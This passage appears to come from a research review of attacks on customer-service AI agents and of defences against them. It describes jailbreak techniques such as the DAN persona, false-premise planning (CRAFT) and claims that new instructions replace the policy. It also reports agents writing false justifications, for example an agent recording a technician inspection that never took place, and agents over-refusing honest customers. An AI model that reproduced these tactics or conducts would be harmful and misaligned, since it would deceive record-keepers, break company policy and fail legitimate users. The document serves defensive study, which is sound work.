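The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against safety. The DAN prompt does this in two ways. Its long list of instructions for playing the character draws on the model's training to follow instructions. It also calls for each answer to start with the character's name, and text that starts that way rarely continues with a refusal.

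Their second cause, *mismatched generalisation*, arises because pre-training covers far more situations than safety training, so a model can understand a request in a form that no safety example resembled. In 2023, encoding a request was enough to get past safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to combined attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually may together take it beyond what its safety training covered.

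Wei and colleagues tested the first idea by altering their prompts. One attack told the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic acceptance, and it stopped working on GPT-4 when they substituted a plain greeting. Another attack forbade the usual wording of refusals. When they reversed its rules, the attack produced no forbidden behaviour on any prompt in the dataset. These interventions show that the details of the wording caused the failures. The evidence for the training explanation is less direct, because nobody in these experiments retrained a model with different objectives to see whether the weakness disappeared.

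The competing-objectives explanation applies readily to customer service. The agent is trained to do what the customer wants, but the policy forbids some of what customers ask for. Nakash and colleagues argue that agents tend to treat the policy and the customer's request as equally important, and that training for helpfulness often makes this worse. Mismatched generalisation probably applies as well. A developer can train a model to refuse thousands of requests for weapon instructions, but the developer cannot know in advance what every airline and shop will forbid.

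### What happens to the default persona

More recently, Lu and colleagues looked inside models to see whether role-play moves them away from their default character. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. The roles differed mainly in how close they were to the default assistant. Consultants and reviewers were near it, while ghosts and bards were far away. The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* as the direction from the average role to the default assistant.

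They then tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they got the question alone. Pushing the internal activity towards the assistant end lowered the rate. In two of the models, the researchers also tried a gentler method, *activation capping*, which steps in only when the model strays too far:

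$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0).$$

Here $h$ is the internal activity at one layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis, and $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how far along the axis the model is. If that value is above the threshold $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to $\tau$. With the best settings, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

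Lu and colleagues changed the model's internal activity directly, without changing the prompts, so their result is good evidence that the shift in persona helps cause the harmful answers. Their evidence on gradual drift is weaker. The further a model's first answer was from the default assistant persona, the more often the model answered a harmful second question, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Distance also doesn't fully explain the harmful answers, because the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant and the demon gives more of them.

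Lu and colleagues found that models drifted most in conversations about emotional distress or about their own nature, and stayed close to the default during practical, bounded tasks. In one conversation, a model playing a corrupt information broker returned to its normal range after a few practical questions, and then refused the next harmful request about half the time. The researchers didn't test service conversations, but cancelling a flight is a practical, bounded task, so their results suggest that many agents give forbidden refunds while still firmly in the assistant persona. An agent that accepts a false insurance claim and politely processes the cancellation is behaving as a helpful assistant would if the claim were true.

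This also makes drift an unlikely explanation for the rapport effect, because an honest request to change who collects an order is the kind of message that should keep a model near its default.

None of the three models was a leading commercial one. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 leading models from 10 organisations, over very long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. A single reminder largely restored the intended manner. But the drift was mostly in the models' tone and in how they described themselves, so it is weak evidence of whether they would break a company's rules.

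### The story matters more than the character

The persona may not be the most important part of a role-play prompt. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) splits such prompts into a persona, a scenario, and instructions on how to answer, and tests every combination on four open models. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding a persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points.

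That fits the customer-service cases. The British customer apparently did not need a persona, and the most effective part of Nakash and colleagues' attacker was its false account of the facts.

The researchers also measured how strongly the models' internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. A score of 1 means about as strongly as without role-play. In the three models where they could make the comparison, when role-play overcame a refusal, the distinction was still strong at the request itself, at 0.75 to 0.80, but fell to 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer began. When the model refused despite the role-play, the score where the answer began was 0.26 to 0.30.

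Those scores are correlations, so Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the models' internal activity at the start of the answer. Some edits restored refusal in every case, but the team had chosen them using the same requests. Other edits reduced harmful compliance on requests held back for testing, but one of them also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. A customer-service agent edited this way would refuse far too many harmless requests.

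Other research suggests that no single account covers every model. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), strengthening refusal alone reduced role-play attacks to 38.0%, and also suppressing the persona reduced them to 17.5%. The researchers linked the need for both edits to models without the transformer design that most commercial models use. In the transformers they examined, the persona and refusal were related in the opposite way.

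The same persona can also affect different attacks very differently. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that giving Llama-2-7B a conscientious personality raised the success rate of one automated attack by 56 points and another by 4, but did not change that of a third. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that successful persona attacks coincide with stronger internal activity linked to an "evil" character. This is a correlation, and it has little bearing on customers who want the agent to be generous.

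### The same words can be allowed or forbidden

All of these interventions concern harmful requests, and Chowdhury and colleagues could write a harmless version of each request by changing its goal. But a request for a forbidden cancellation can be worded exactly like a request for a permitted one, so the ability to recognise harm doesn't help a model decide which customer to refuse. The agent has to fetch the reservation record, apply the right rule and stick to the result, and a persuasive customer can interfere at each step.

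Even when the wording changes, the difference between an allowed request and a forbidden one can be slight. In one pair of tasks from Hashemi Rad and colleagues, the customer in the allowed version asks for a refund to a gift card already on the account. In the forbidden version, the customer asks for a new gift card sent to an outside email address, without the approval that the policy requires. An agent trained to be wary of all gift-card refunds would block the honest customer too.

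Better training cannot help when the records lack the deciding fact, such as whether a traveller was ill. If an honest customer and a liar have equivalent bookings and send the same messages, the model receives the same sequence $x$ for both, so it must give each possible reply the same probability in both cases. The airline has to ask for proof of illness or accept that it will pay some false claims.

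## How often the attacks succeed in tests

In controlled tests, simulated customers who wanted something forbidden got it in 0% to 80% of conversations. The range is wide because researchers varied the model, the company's rules and the attacker's skill. In June 2025, Nakash and colleagues at IBM tested models from 2024 against an attacker who had the company's policy. In November 2026, Hashemi Rad and colleagues published tests of much newer models against an attacker who did not have the policy. Both teams used simulated customers and an invented database, as τ-bench does.

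### An attacker who has read the policy

Nakash and colleagues needed requests that a policy forbids, but τ-bench consists mostly of requests that an agent should handle. They ran an agent with no policy on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, compared its actions with the correct ones, and inspected the differences by hand. In 20 tasks, the customer wanted something against the rules, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket or buying insurance after booking. These 20 tasks and 30 retail cases make up a test set called τ-break.

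Their automated attacker, CRAFT, consists of four modules, each a language model with its own instructions. One finds the parts of the policy relevant to the request, another chooses a false premise that would make the request legitimate, and a third lists true facts the attacker should not mention. The last module holds the conversation, which can run to 30 turns. Planning takes only three extra model calls per case, and the attacker reuses the plan each time it tries that case.

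Nakash and colleagues compared CRAFT with five simpler attacks on the airline cases. GPT-4o played both the customer and the agent, and each case ran four times, so each single-attempt rate below covers 80 conversations.

| Attack | Success in a single attempt | Cases with at least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional manipulation | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Claiming that new instructions replace the policy | 47.5% | 70.0% |
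| Insistent repetition | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Plain asking | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| DAN persona | 35.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o took a forbidden action in 34 of 80 conversations (42.5%) with a customer who used no particular tactics. That rate was already far too high, because an airline that deployed the model would have lost money to people who had never heard of jailbreaks. CRAFT's planning raised it by 27.5 percentage points, to 70%.

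The planning sometimes added much less when other models acted as the agent. It raised GPT-4o's success rate as an attacker from 47.5% to 67.5% against Llama 3.3, but only from 52.5% to 53.8% against DeepSeek-V3. Nakash and colleagues tested all 25 pairings of five attacking models with five agents, and CRAFT succeeded 61.1% of the time on average, compared with 46.7% for plain asking.

The attacker doesn't need a powerful model. With the small Llama 3.1 8B writing the attacker's messages, CRAFT succeeded in 47.5% of airline attempts, compared with 28.8% when the same model asked directly.

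The false premise is the most important part of CRAFT. Removing it cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 47%. Removing the module that reads the policy cut the rate to 55%, so knowing the rules also helps the attacker a good deal. Removing both the false premise and the advice on what to hide left the rate at 50%, slightly higher than removing the false premise alone. An attack shouldn't improve when it loses another component, so differences of three or four points in these tests are probably noise.

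All five agents (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3) are now several generations old. The attack success rates show how models behaved in 2024 and are a poor basis for estimating a company's losses today. The comparison between attacks is probably less outdated than the rates.

### Why a famous persona did worse than plain asking

DAN had the lowest success rate of the attacks tested, despite its fame. Nakash and colleagues argue that agents working under a policy are not vulnerable to the surface-level tactics that work on general-purpose models.

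The likely reason is that the persona gives the agent no grounds for granting the refund. DAN targets the content rules of the model's developer, which are unrelated to an airline's fare conditions. The persona also makes the customer look suspicious, whereas a plain request can succeed if the agent misreads a rule or fails to look up the fare type. Since agents in these tests usually refused once they recognised bad intent, the persona may turn a conversation that the agent would have got wrong into a refusal. DAN had also circulated publicly long before GPT-4o came out, which gave developers time to train against it.

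Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The gap between DAN and plain asking is also only six conversations out of 80. The results are much stronger evidence that DAN didn't help the attacker than that it made the attack less likely to work.

CRAFT also uses role-play in the wider sense, since it asks the agent to accept an invented situation. But it first reads the company's policy and chooses a situation in which the forbidden action appears to follow from the rules.

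### Skipping the identity check

Most retail requests in τ-bench comply with the policy. Nakash and colleagues therefore added a rule that the agent must verify a secret token before taking any sensitive action on a customer's account. They also gave the agent a tool for checking the token, which they programmed to reject every token. The customer could ask for something ordinary, such as a change to an order, and the attack succeeded if the agent made the change anyway.

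With GPT-4o as the attacker, CRAFT succeeded in 2.5% of single attempts against GPT-4o and 31.7% against Qwen2.5, the weakest agent. Asking plainly never worked on GPT-4o and worked on Qwen2.5 in 18.3% of attempts. Over four attempts, CRAFT succeeded at least once in 6.7% of cases against GPT-4o and 46.7% against Qwen2.5. The paper's discussion gives only the four-attempt figures and calls them success rates, so readers could easily mistake them for the chance that one conversation works.

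Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 70% of airline attempts and 2.5% of retail attempts. In the retail cases, an agent that used the checking tool got an explicit failure message. In the airline cases, the agent had to fetch a record, find the right rule among many and apply it while the customer argued. That difference probably explains much of the gap, although the two sets of cases also differ in their policies, tools and requests.

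### What retries add

Nakash and colleagues use *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of *k* attack attempts succeeds. The name comes from tests of models that write code, where a pass is a good result, but here a pass means the attack succeeded. Pass@1 is the ordinary attack success rate.

Suppose an attack works in two of four runs. There are six ways to choose two of those runs, and only one of the six consists of two failures. So

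$$\text{pass@2}=1-\binom{2}{2}\Big/\binom{4}{2}=1-\frac{1}{6}\approx 0.83.$$

Pass@4 uses all four runs of each case, so it is the share of cases in which the attack succeeded at least once. CRAFT's pass@4 of 85.0% means it succeeded at least once in 17 of the 20 airline cases.

A customer can keep trying for much longer than four attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

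$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, a customer who keeps trying has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, 65% in ten and 88% in 20.

Repeated attempts on the same case are not independent. In the airline tests, CRAFT succeeded in 70% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, four of them would succeed at least once in 99% of cases, but CRAFT managed only 85%. It failed every time in three cases and succeeded in 56 of the 68 conversations in the other 17. The agent had particular weaknesses that changed little between runs, and reusing the plan may have made the runs even more alike.

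In an extreme case, an average success rate of 10% could mean that one kind of request always works and nine others never do. A customer who used the kind that works would need only one attempt, while 20 attempts at any of the others would all fail.

People can also do better than the formula suggests because they learn from earlier attempts. CRAFT started each run with no information from the last one, but a person who sees which part of a story the agent questioned can change that part in the next chat. Attackers can also share a version that worked, as the Instagram attackers did. The company may learn too, if it links repeated chats to one account and looks into them. The average rate alone can't predict a particular customer's chances, so the 88% is best read as a warning about repeated attempts.

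Retries matter less when many people each try once. If 1,000 customers each make one attempt with a 10% chance of working, the company should expect about 100 attempts to succeed, whether or not they all exploit the same weakness.

### An attacker who has to find the rules by talking

TACT-Bench is set at an invented retailer, where the agent has 33 tools. Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote 17 attack scenarios, including sending a refund to an unapproved destination, returning goods after the deadline and seeing somebody else's pharmacy purchases. They based each scenario on a plausible fraud and made sure the agent's policy explicitly prohibited it, so the agent never had to guess whether a request was improper.

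Each attacker has a story, a personality and a list of tactics to work through as the agent refuses. The tactics include urgency, invented approvals and appeals to a manager. GPT-5.6-SOL plays the customer and decides what to say next based on the agent's replies.

Every scenario has at least one matched honest request, which the agent handles in a separate conversation. Without these requests, an agent that couldn't use the refund tool would look secure. The researchers made eight more copies of each task with different names, accounts and orders, for a total of 153 attacks and 207 honest requests per model.

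In one recorded conversation, an agent broke a rule it had followed earlier. The customer was returning a $129.99 speaker and wanted store credit sent to a new email address. The agent correctly refused twice because there was no approval on the account. The customer then suggested that the agent's view of the account was out of date. The agent tested this by trying to issue the credit, assuming the software would reject it if it was unapproved. The software issued the credit, and the agent told the customer that an approval must have existed after all.

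In another test, a customer reported a small tear on a $1,899 sofa. The agent, Mistral-Large-3, said a technician would have to inspect the damage before the company could send a replacement. The customer replied as though the inspection had already happened. The agent shipped a new sofa, let the customer keep the old one, and wrote in the company's records that a technician had found the sofa to be a total loss, although no technician had visited.

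Claude Opus 4.8 was presented with the same made-up approval as the agent in the speaker case. It refused the return through 15 customer messages, then completed it and issued the refund to a gift card already on the account.

### Failures that gain the attacker nothing

The attack-induced failure rate ranges from 28.19% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48.37% for Mistral-Large-3. This rate includes both forbidden actions and failures to complete the request that the policy allows. Hashemi Rad and colleagues report the two outcomes separately in an appendix, where the results look considerably different.

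| Model | Total failure rate | Called a forbidden tool | Made another unauthorised change | Only left the allowed request undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.19% | 6.04% | 0.00% | 22.15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.56% | 12.75% | 0.67% | 20.13% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 35.95% | 12.42% | 0.00% | 23.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.48% | 21.57% | 1.96% | 18.95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.06% | 20.92% | 2.61% | 23.53% |
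| Mistral-Large-3 | 48.37% | 22.88% | 1.96% | 23.53% |
| Mean | 39.27% | 16.09% | 1.20% | 21.97% |

Attackers got Claude Opus 4.8 to take an unauthorised action in about 6% of conversations, and Mistral-Large-3 in about 25%. That is a fourfold difference, while the models' total rates differ by less than a factor of two. Even these figures may slightly overstate what attackers gained, because a call to a forbidden tool counts whether or not it achieves anything.

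More than half of the average failure rate comes from allowed requests that the agent left undone, and the six models fail this way at similar rates. This kind of failure is possible only in the eight of 17 scenarios that end with a permitted change to the database. GPT-5.6-SOL left the request undone in 36 of its 72 conversations in those scenarios.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues suggest that an agent may go on treating the customer as malicious. The models probably don't lack the ability, since they completed 92.7% of the matched honest requests on average. The agent may also have done something sensible, such as handing the customer to a member of staff, and failed because the test accepts only one end state. The breakdown doesn't distinguish these two explanations, but the difference would matter to a company. Refusing a fraudster's last, legitimate request does little harm, but an agent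 that stays suspicious might also refuse an honest customer who has merely argued too long.

The failure rate depends even more on the scenario than on the model. No agent failed when a customer tried to return a final-sale item, while the average failure rate for redirected refunds was 90.7%. In conversations about late returns, the three open-weight models, which anyone can download, failed at least 88.9% of the time, and the three commercial models never failed. Repeating part of the test three times with two of the models gave similar totals each time. But because the test had only 17 scenarios, Hashemi Rad and colleagues estimate that the average failure rate of 39.3% could plausibly be anything from 24% to 55%.

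Claude Opus 4.8 failed all 14 scored conversations across two scenarios, one about changing account-recovery details and one about a refund without a return. It called a forbidden tool in only nine conversations in the whole test, so at least five of these failures gained the attacker nothing.

### Tactics against plain persistence

When the researchers gave the simulated customer the same goals and facts but no prescribed tactics, the mean failure rate fell from 39.3% to 20.5%. Logical persuasion produced a rate of 21.0% and gradual escalation from a harmless topic 20.3%, so neither did noticeably better than improvising. The foot-in-the-door technique did a little better, at 25.2%.

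This fits the airline results, where generic attacks worked little better than plain requests, but a story built around the particular rule worked much better. However, the evidence for the newer attack is weaker than the averages imply. Because the test used few scenarios, the attack's advantage over foot-in-the-door could be anywhere from zero to 29 percentage points. The published breakdown by type of failure also covers only the full attack, so some of its advantage may come from causing the agent to withhold legitimate help.

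Politeness made a fairly small difference. A commanding tone raised Mistral-Large-3's failure rate from 48.4% to 54.9% and lowered GPT-5.6-SOL's from 36.0% to 34.6%.

The unrelated honest task described in the previous section had a much larger effect, raising the mean failure rate from 39.3% to 56.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 again had the lowest rate, at 42.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest, at 66.0%. The rise varied widely across scenarios. Failures went from 7.4% to 90.8% for undeserved promotional credits, from 33.3% to 95.8% for disputed trade-in values, and from 22.2% to 75.4% for claims of missing items. These three scenarios account for about two-thirds of the average rise, and the other 14 rose by about seven percentage points on average. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found no increase in four of the 17. To learn whether rapport makes its own agent easier to sway, a company would have to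 test the requests that agent handles.

GPT-4o's 70% and Claude Opus 4.8's 6% come from studies that used different policies, requests, attackers and ways of counting. Newer models may well be much harder to manipulate, but the gap between these rates isn't enough to show it. GPT-4o's rate in the retail identity cases was only 2.5%, which is lower than Claude Opus 4.8's but doesn't show that GPT-4o is safer. The three commercial models in TACT-Bench have since had successors, so its rates may already be out of date for companies that use the latest versions.

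Both teams also tested defences. Changes to the prompt made CRAFT succeed less often but did not stop it, and checks on tool calls lowered the failure rate in TACT-Bench by eight or nine percentage points.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Neither study used human attackers. Hashemi Rad and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the model playing the customer by replacing GPT-5.6-SOL with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in tests of three agents. Failure rates fell by 3.4 percentage points on average, and the agents' ranking stayed the same.

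The swap also revealed a small bias in the results. The researchers had left out eight of 918 conversations because the provider's safety filter stopped GPT-5.6-SOL from playing the attacker. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the attacker in those eight, the agent failed every time.

Two simulators can agree with each other even if neither behaves like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People wrote more short messages, were less polite and complained more. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages.

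Tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate how well an agent does with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected retail tasks that a GPT-4o agent had never completed with simulated customers. The agent completed 30.8% of them with people in the United States. On tasks that it had completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Scores also depend on the simulator. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with seven simulators and got average scores from 0.644 to 0.796.

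All three of these studies used honest tasks, so they don't show whether simulated attacks succeed more or less often than real ones. The error could go either way. The most common fault Jain and Sandhu found was that simulators gave information before the agent asked for it, which might expose a simulated fraudster. They also warn that a simulator can follow its instructions well and still underrepresent adversarial behaviour. A practised fraudster may have better stories than a model does, and can reuse at one company what worked at another. But a simulated attacker won't quit out of boredom, and most people would probably give up long before the fifteenth message.

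The half of TACT-Bench that tests honest customers has the same weakness. If real customers are harder to serve than simulated ones, fewer than 92.7% of legitimate requests would succeed, and some groups of customers might face more failures than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test in which one model plays every customer would not reveal a gap like that.

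Real attackers also face risks that simulated customers don't. They may be using an account in their own name, with a payment card attached, and a company that notices a false claim can close the account or reverse the refund. Every attack conversation in these tests starts with a customer who has already decided to cheat. The share of real customers who would try is unknown, and a company's losses depend directly on it. At Claude Opus 4.8's rate of about 6%, one attacker in every 1,000 conversations would mean roughly six forbidden actions per 100,000 conversations, and one in every 100 would mean about 60.

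## Fixes made in the prompt

The quickest way to protect an agent is to change its prompt. This requires no retraining and little or no new software, so a company can often have a fix running the same day. The fix can add the policy, a warning about a particular trick, a statement that the policy outranks the customer, or reminders of the policy during the conversation. In tests, stating the policy makes by far the biggest difference.

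### Stating the policy

In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Shang, Du and colleagues at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, compared the same agent with and without a policy in its prompt. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, ran in simulated environments, each with its own database and working tools.

The rules for each environment came from ten templates. One template caps the size of an operation, for example by forbidding transfers above $500. Others restrict users to their own records, limit how far back an entry can be dated, or require approval for large amounts. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote requests that either broke a rule or complied with the policy. Every forbidden request involved a tool that the policy permitted, so the agent couldn't do well just by avoiding certain tools. It had to check details such as the amount or the owner of the record.

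The main test has 535 forbidden requests and 535 allowed ones. An attack succeeds if at least one forbidden call goes through. Attacks succeeded on 98.5% of the forbidden requests without the policy and 14.8% (79 requests) with it. But the policy also led the agent to refuse 8.8% of the allowed requests (47 requests), up from none. A smaller test in other environments gave similar results.

The starting rate is so high partly because the researchers kept a forbidden request only if an agent with no policy had made a forbidden tool call. The fall to 14.8% is still good evidence that a current model can read a rule and usually apply it. A determined customer might well succeed more often than that, because the attacker in this test sends a single request and never argues with a refusal.

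The wrong refusals could affect far more people than the attacks. If 10 of every 1,000 customers asked for something forbidden, then at the rates in this test, adding the policy would prevent about eight forbidden actions and turn away 87 of the 990 honest customers. The real number turned away should be lower, because every allowed request in the test concerned something the policy regulates, while many real customers only want to know where their parcel is.

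In the same test, a specially trained guard model made fewer mistakes of both kinds. A company can look for a defence that does this, but it can't solve the problem by dropping its policy.

### Forbidding known tricks

The obvious response to a public attack is to add a line about it to the prompt. The line might tell the agent to ignore requests to take on a new role, or any message claiming that its instructions have changed. The Chevrolet dealership adjusted its chatbot after the Tahoe deal, and a user soon got around the change.

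*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested wording of this kind. The researchers wrote each restriction in up to three strengths. The mildest only states the rule. A stronger version also covers known tricks, such as encoded text, and adds an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The strongest adds a scripted refusal that the model must give.

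Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across 32 model configurations. Stronger wording helped some models but not others, so a line that worked for one company may not work on another company's agent. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. They did worst when the rule restricted which tools they could call, which is the kind of rule that protects refunds. Each test contained only one user message, so these figures don't show how well the wording works against a customer who keeps trying.

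Warnings about overrides also target one of the weaker attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while direct attempts to override the instructions were in a group of methods with rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The benchmark covers harmful content rather than refunds, but the pattern matches the airline tests, where a story built around the policy worked much better than a message claiming that the policy had been replaced.

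A company can't list every false story in advance. The airline policy accepts several grounds for cancelling, and a customer can fake any of them. If the prompt warns the agent about false claims about insurance, the customer can say instead that the airline cancelled the flight.

A broader warning would cover more stories, but it would also affect honest customers. An agent that distrusts everyone who mentions an earlier approval will sometimes refuse a refund that a staff member really did promise.

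### Ranking the policy above the customer

A prompt can also tell the model which text takes priority. Nakash and colleagues put the policy between special tags and added a ranking in which the policy came first, other system instructions second and the customer last. They wanted to correct the agents' tendency to give a customer's request as much weight as the policy.

Nakash and colleagues found that the ranking made little difference. Averaged over the five models they tested, it lowered the success rate of their CRAFT attacker from 67.5% to 64.0%. For customers who simply asked for something forbidden, the rate went from 50.2% to 50.0%. They suggest that a model may recognise the ranking without consistently acting on it.

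Newer models may do better. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on short, conflicting instructions, such as different naming styles for the same data. In one experiment, each instruction had a priority number, and lower numbers were supposed to take precedence. Among replies that obeyed one of the instructions, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the ranking 75.7% of the time, or 95.4% when allowed to reason before answering.

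But none of the 14 models followed even a two-level ranking of instructions 95% of the time, if replies that obeyed neither instruction count as failures. The tests used neutral software tasks in which no one argued for the lower-ranked instruction. A customer who wants a refund will argue, so models would probably follow the same ranking less often in a customer-service chat.

### Repeating the policy

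In a long conversation, the policy ends up far from the latest message. Nakash and colleagues therefore tried reinserting the whole policy before each of the agent's replies, starting after the first couple of messages. They removed each copy after the reply so that copies did not build up.

They also tried a shorter reminder. For each test case, a second model picked out the clauses relevant to the customer's request, and the agent saw only those clauses before each reply, so that the important rules wouldn't get lost in a long document.

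The table below averages their results over the same five models. GPT-4o played the customer throughout. The last two columns show the share of cases in which at least one of four attempts worked.

| Added to the prompt | Plain asking, one attempt | CRAFT, one attempt | Plain asking, four attempts | CRAFT, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.2% | 67.5% | 69% | 85% |
| Ranking of policy over customer | 50.0% | 64.0% | 72% | 84% |
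| Whole policy before each reply | 42.3% | 56.8% | 62% | 79% |
| Relevant clauses before each reply | 34.0% | 51.5% | 51% | 76% |

Repeating the relevant clauses worked best, but CRAFT still succeeded about half the time in a single attempt. Over four attempts, it succeeded at least once in 76% of cases. The paper reports a figure above 80%, which doesn't match its results for the individual models. None of these defences would do much to stop a customer who can open a new chat after each refusal.

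The averages hide large differences between models. With the relevant clauses, CRAFT's single-attempt success rate fell from 70.0% to 36.2% against GPT-4o, but only from 80.0% to 71.2% against Qwen2.5. Against Llama 3.3, CRAFT succeeded at least once in four attempts in 90% of cases, with or without the clauses.

Attacks on DeepSeek-V3 seemed to succeed more often with every defence than with none. However, the paper gives two success rates for the undefended model, 48.8% in the defence results and 53.8% in the main results. If the higher figure is right, most of the apparent increase disappears.

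The short reminder also had an advantage in the tests, because the researchers chose its clauses in advance from the request written into each test case. The agent therefore got the right rules whatever the customer said. A live system would have to choose the clauses from the conversation, and it might leave out the one that mattered if a customer talked about illness and insurance but never mentioned the fare type.

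In TACT-Bench, Hashemi Rad and colleagues re-sent the full policy once as a reminder, just before the attack. The overall failure rate barely changed, and chance could easily explain the small difference. The rate rose from 49.8% to 56.5% for GPT-5.6-SOL and fell from 50.9% to 46.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Across both models, 89.4% of conversations ended the same way with and without the reminder.

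The two studies may be consistent. Nakash and colleagues repeated the policy before every reply, whereas a single reminder gets further back in the conversation as the attacker tries more tactics. The newer models in TACT-Bench may also have retained the policy well enough that another copy added nothing.

How failure is measured could also matter, because TACT-Bench's failure rate includes allowed requests left undone. A reminder that made the agent stricter could reduce forbidden actions but increase undone requests by about as much. Hashemi Rad and colleagues report only the total for this experiment, so we can't tell whether that happened.

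### Why more text has a limited effect

A prompt fix only adds text to the sequence the model reads, so it can't rule out a forbidden reply, and the customer can always add more text in response.

Where a policy appears in the prompt strongly affects whether some models follow it. When Laddha and colleagues put a policy first, in the system message, and a conflicting instruction later, Qwen 3 models followed the policy only 6% to 17% of the time. In a related test, moving the policy after the conflicting instruction raised compliance with the policy by 20 to 48 percentage points. This effect may explain why reminders before every reply help somewhat. But even when the policy came last, models followed it in most conflicts in only three of the ten Qwen 3 set-ups. The experiment used one-line instructions and no commercial models, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how a commercial agent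 with a long policy would behave.

The models also rarely mentioned that they had dropped an instruction. At most 2.9% of replies flagged the conflict or hedged. If a customer-service agent behaves the same way, the company's chat logs will show a refund but no sign of the conflict.

The agent also can't learn from a longer prompt whether a customer is telling the truth. The prompt can instruct the agent to trust the company's records over the customer's word, and Kang and colleagues credit a rule like this with much of their verifier's resistance to false claims. The rule works for facts a tool can look up, but not for those missing from the records, such as a traveller's illness.

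Strict wording can also turn away honest customers, so a prompt fix that looks effective may simply have made the agent less helpful. Nakash and colleagues' defence results don't show whether this happened, because all their test cases involve forbidden actions. Repeating the relevant clauses may have worked partly by making the agent more cautious with everyone, including honest customers. A company that copies the method should test it on allowed requests before relying on it.

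### Training a model to follow a ranking

A developer can also train a model to rank its instructions, instead of relying only on the prompt. OpenAI researchers proposed this in 2024 as the *instruction hierarchy*. The original version ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. OpenAI later added a rank for developers, between the system and the user. An airline's policy would normally go in the developer's message, which ranks below OpenAI's own rules and above anything the customer writes.

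Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Start with all possible responses and go through the ranks from the top. Let $R_{i-1}$ be the set of responses that remain after the higher ranks, and let $S_i$ be the set that satisfies the instructions at rank $i$. Then

$$R_i = R_{i-1}\cap S_i \ \text{ if any response is in both sets, and } \ R_i = R_{i-1} \ \text{ if none is.}$$

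The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. For example, if the policy rules out cancelling a ticket and the customer demands a cancellation, the model should ignore the demand.

Guo and colleagues trained this behaviour with simple tasks that a program can score, such as keeping a PIN secret or never using a certain word. An attacking model wrote a message meant to make the target model break the rule, tested it, and revised it using the result. The target, GPT-5-Mini, then answered the final message several times, and the training rewarded the answers that followed the rule. As the target improved, the attacker had to find harder messages.

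On tasks like these, the training raised the average share of responses that respected the ranking from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. The trained model also did better against an attack that inserts a fake system message and gives the attacker authority. This attack is similar to a customer posing as the company.

In the most convincing test, Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers to attack the models and offered a bounty, usually $510 per challenge, to be split among those who succeeded. The workers could revise their attacks as often as they liked. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts against the trained model, an average of 52 per task compared with 33.

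Only 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained model worked. A company that looked at that figure alone would badly underestimate how likely someone is to succeed by trying repeatedly.

Guo and colleagues also trained another model to attack the improved one, whose weights they kept fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. Training a model on a ranking makes attacks harder, but it is less certain to stop them than a check in code.

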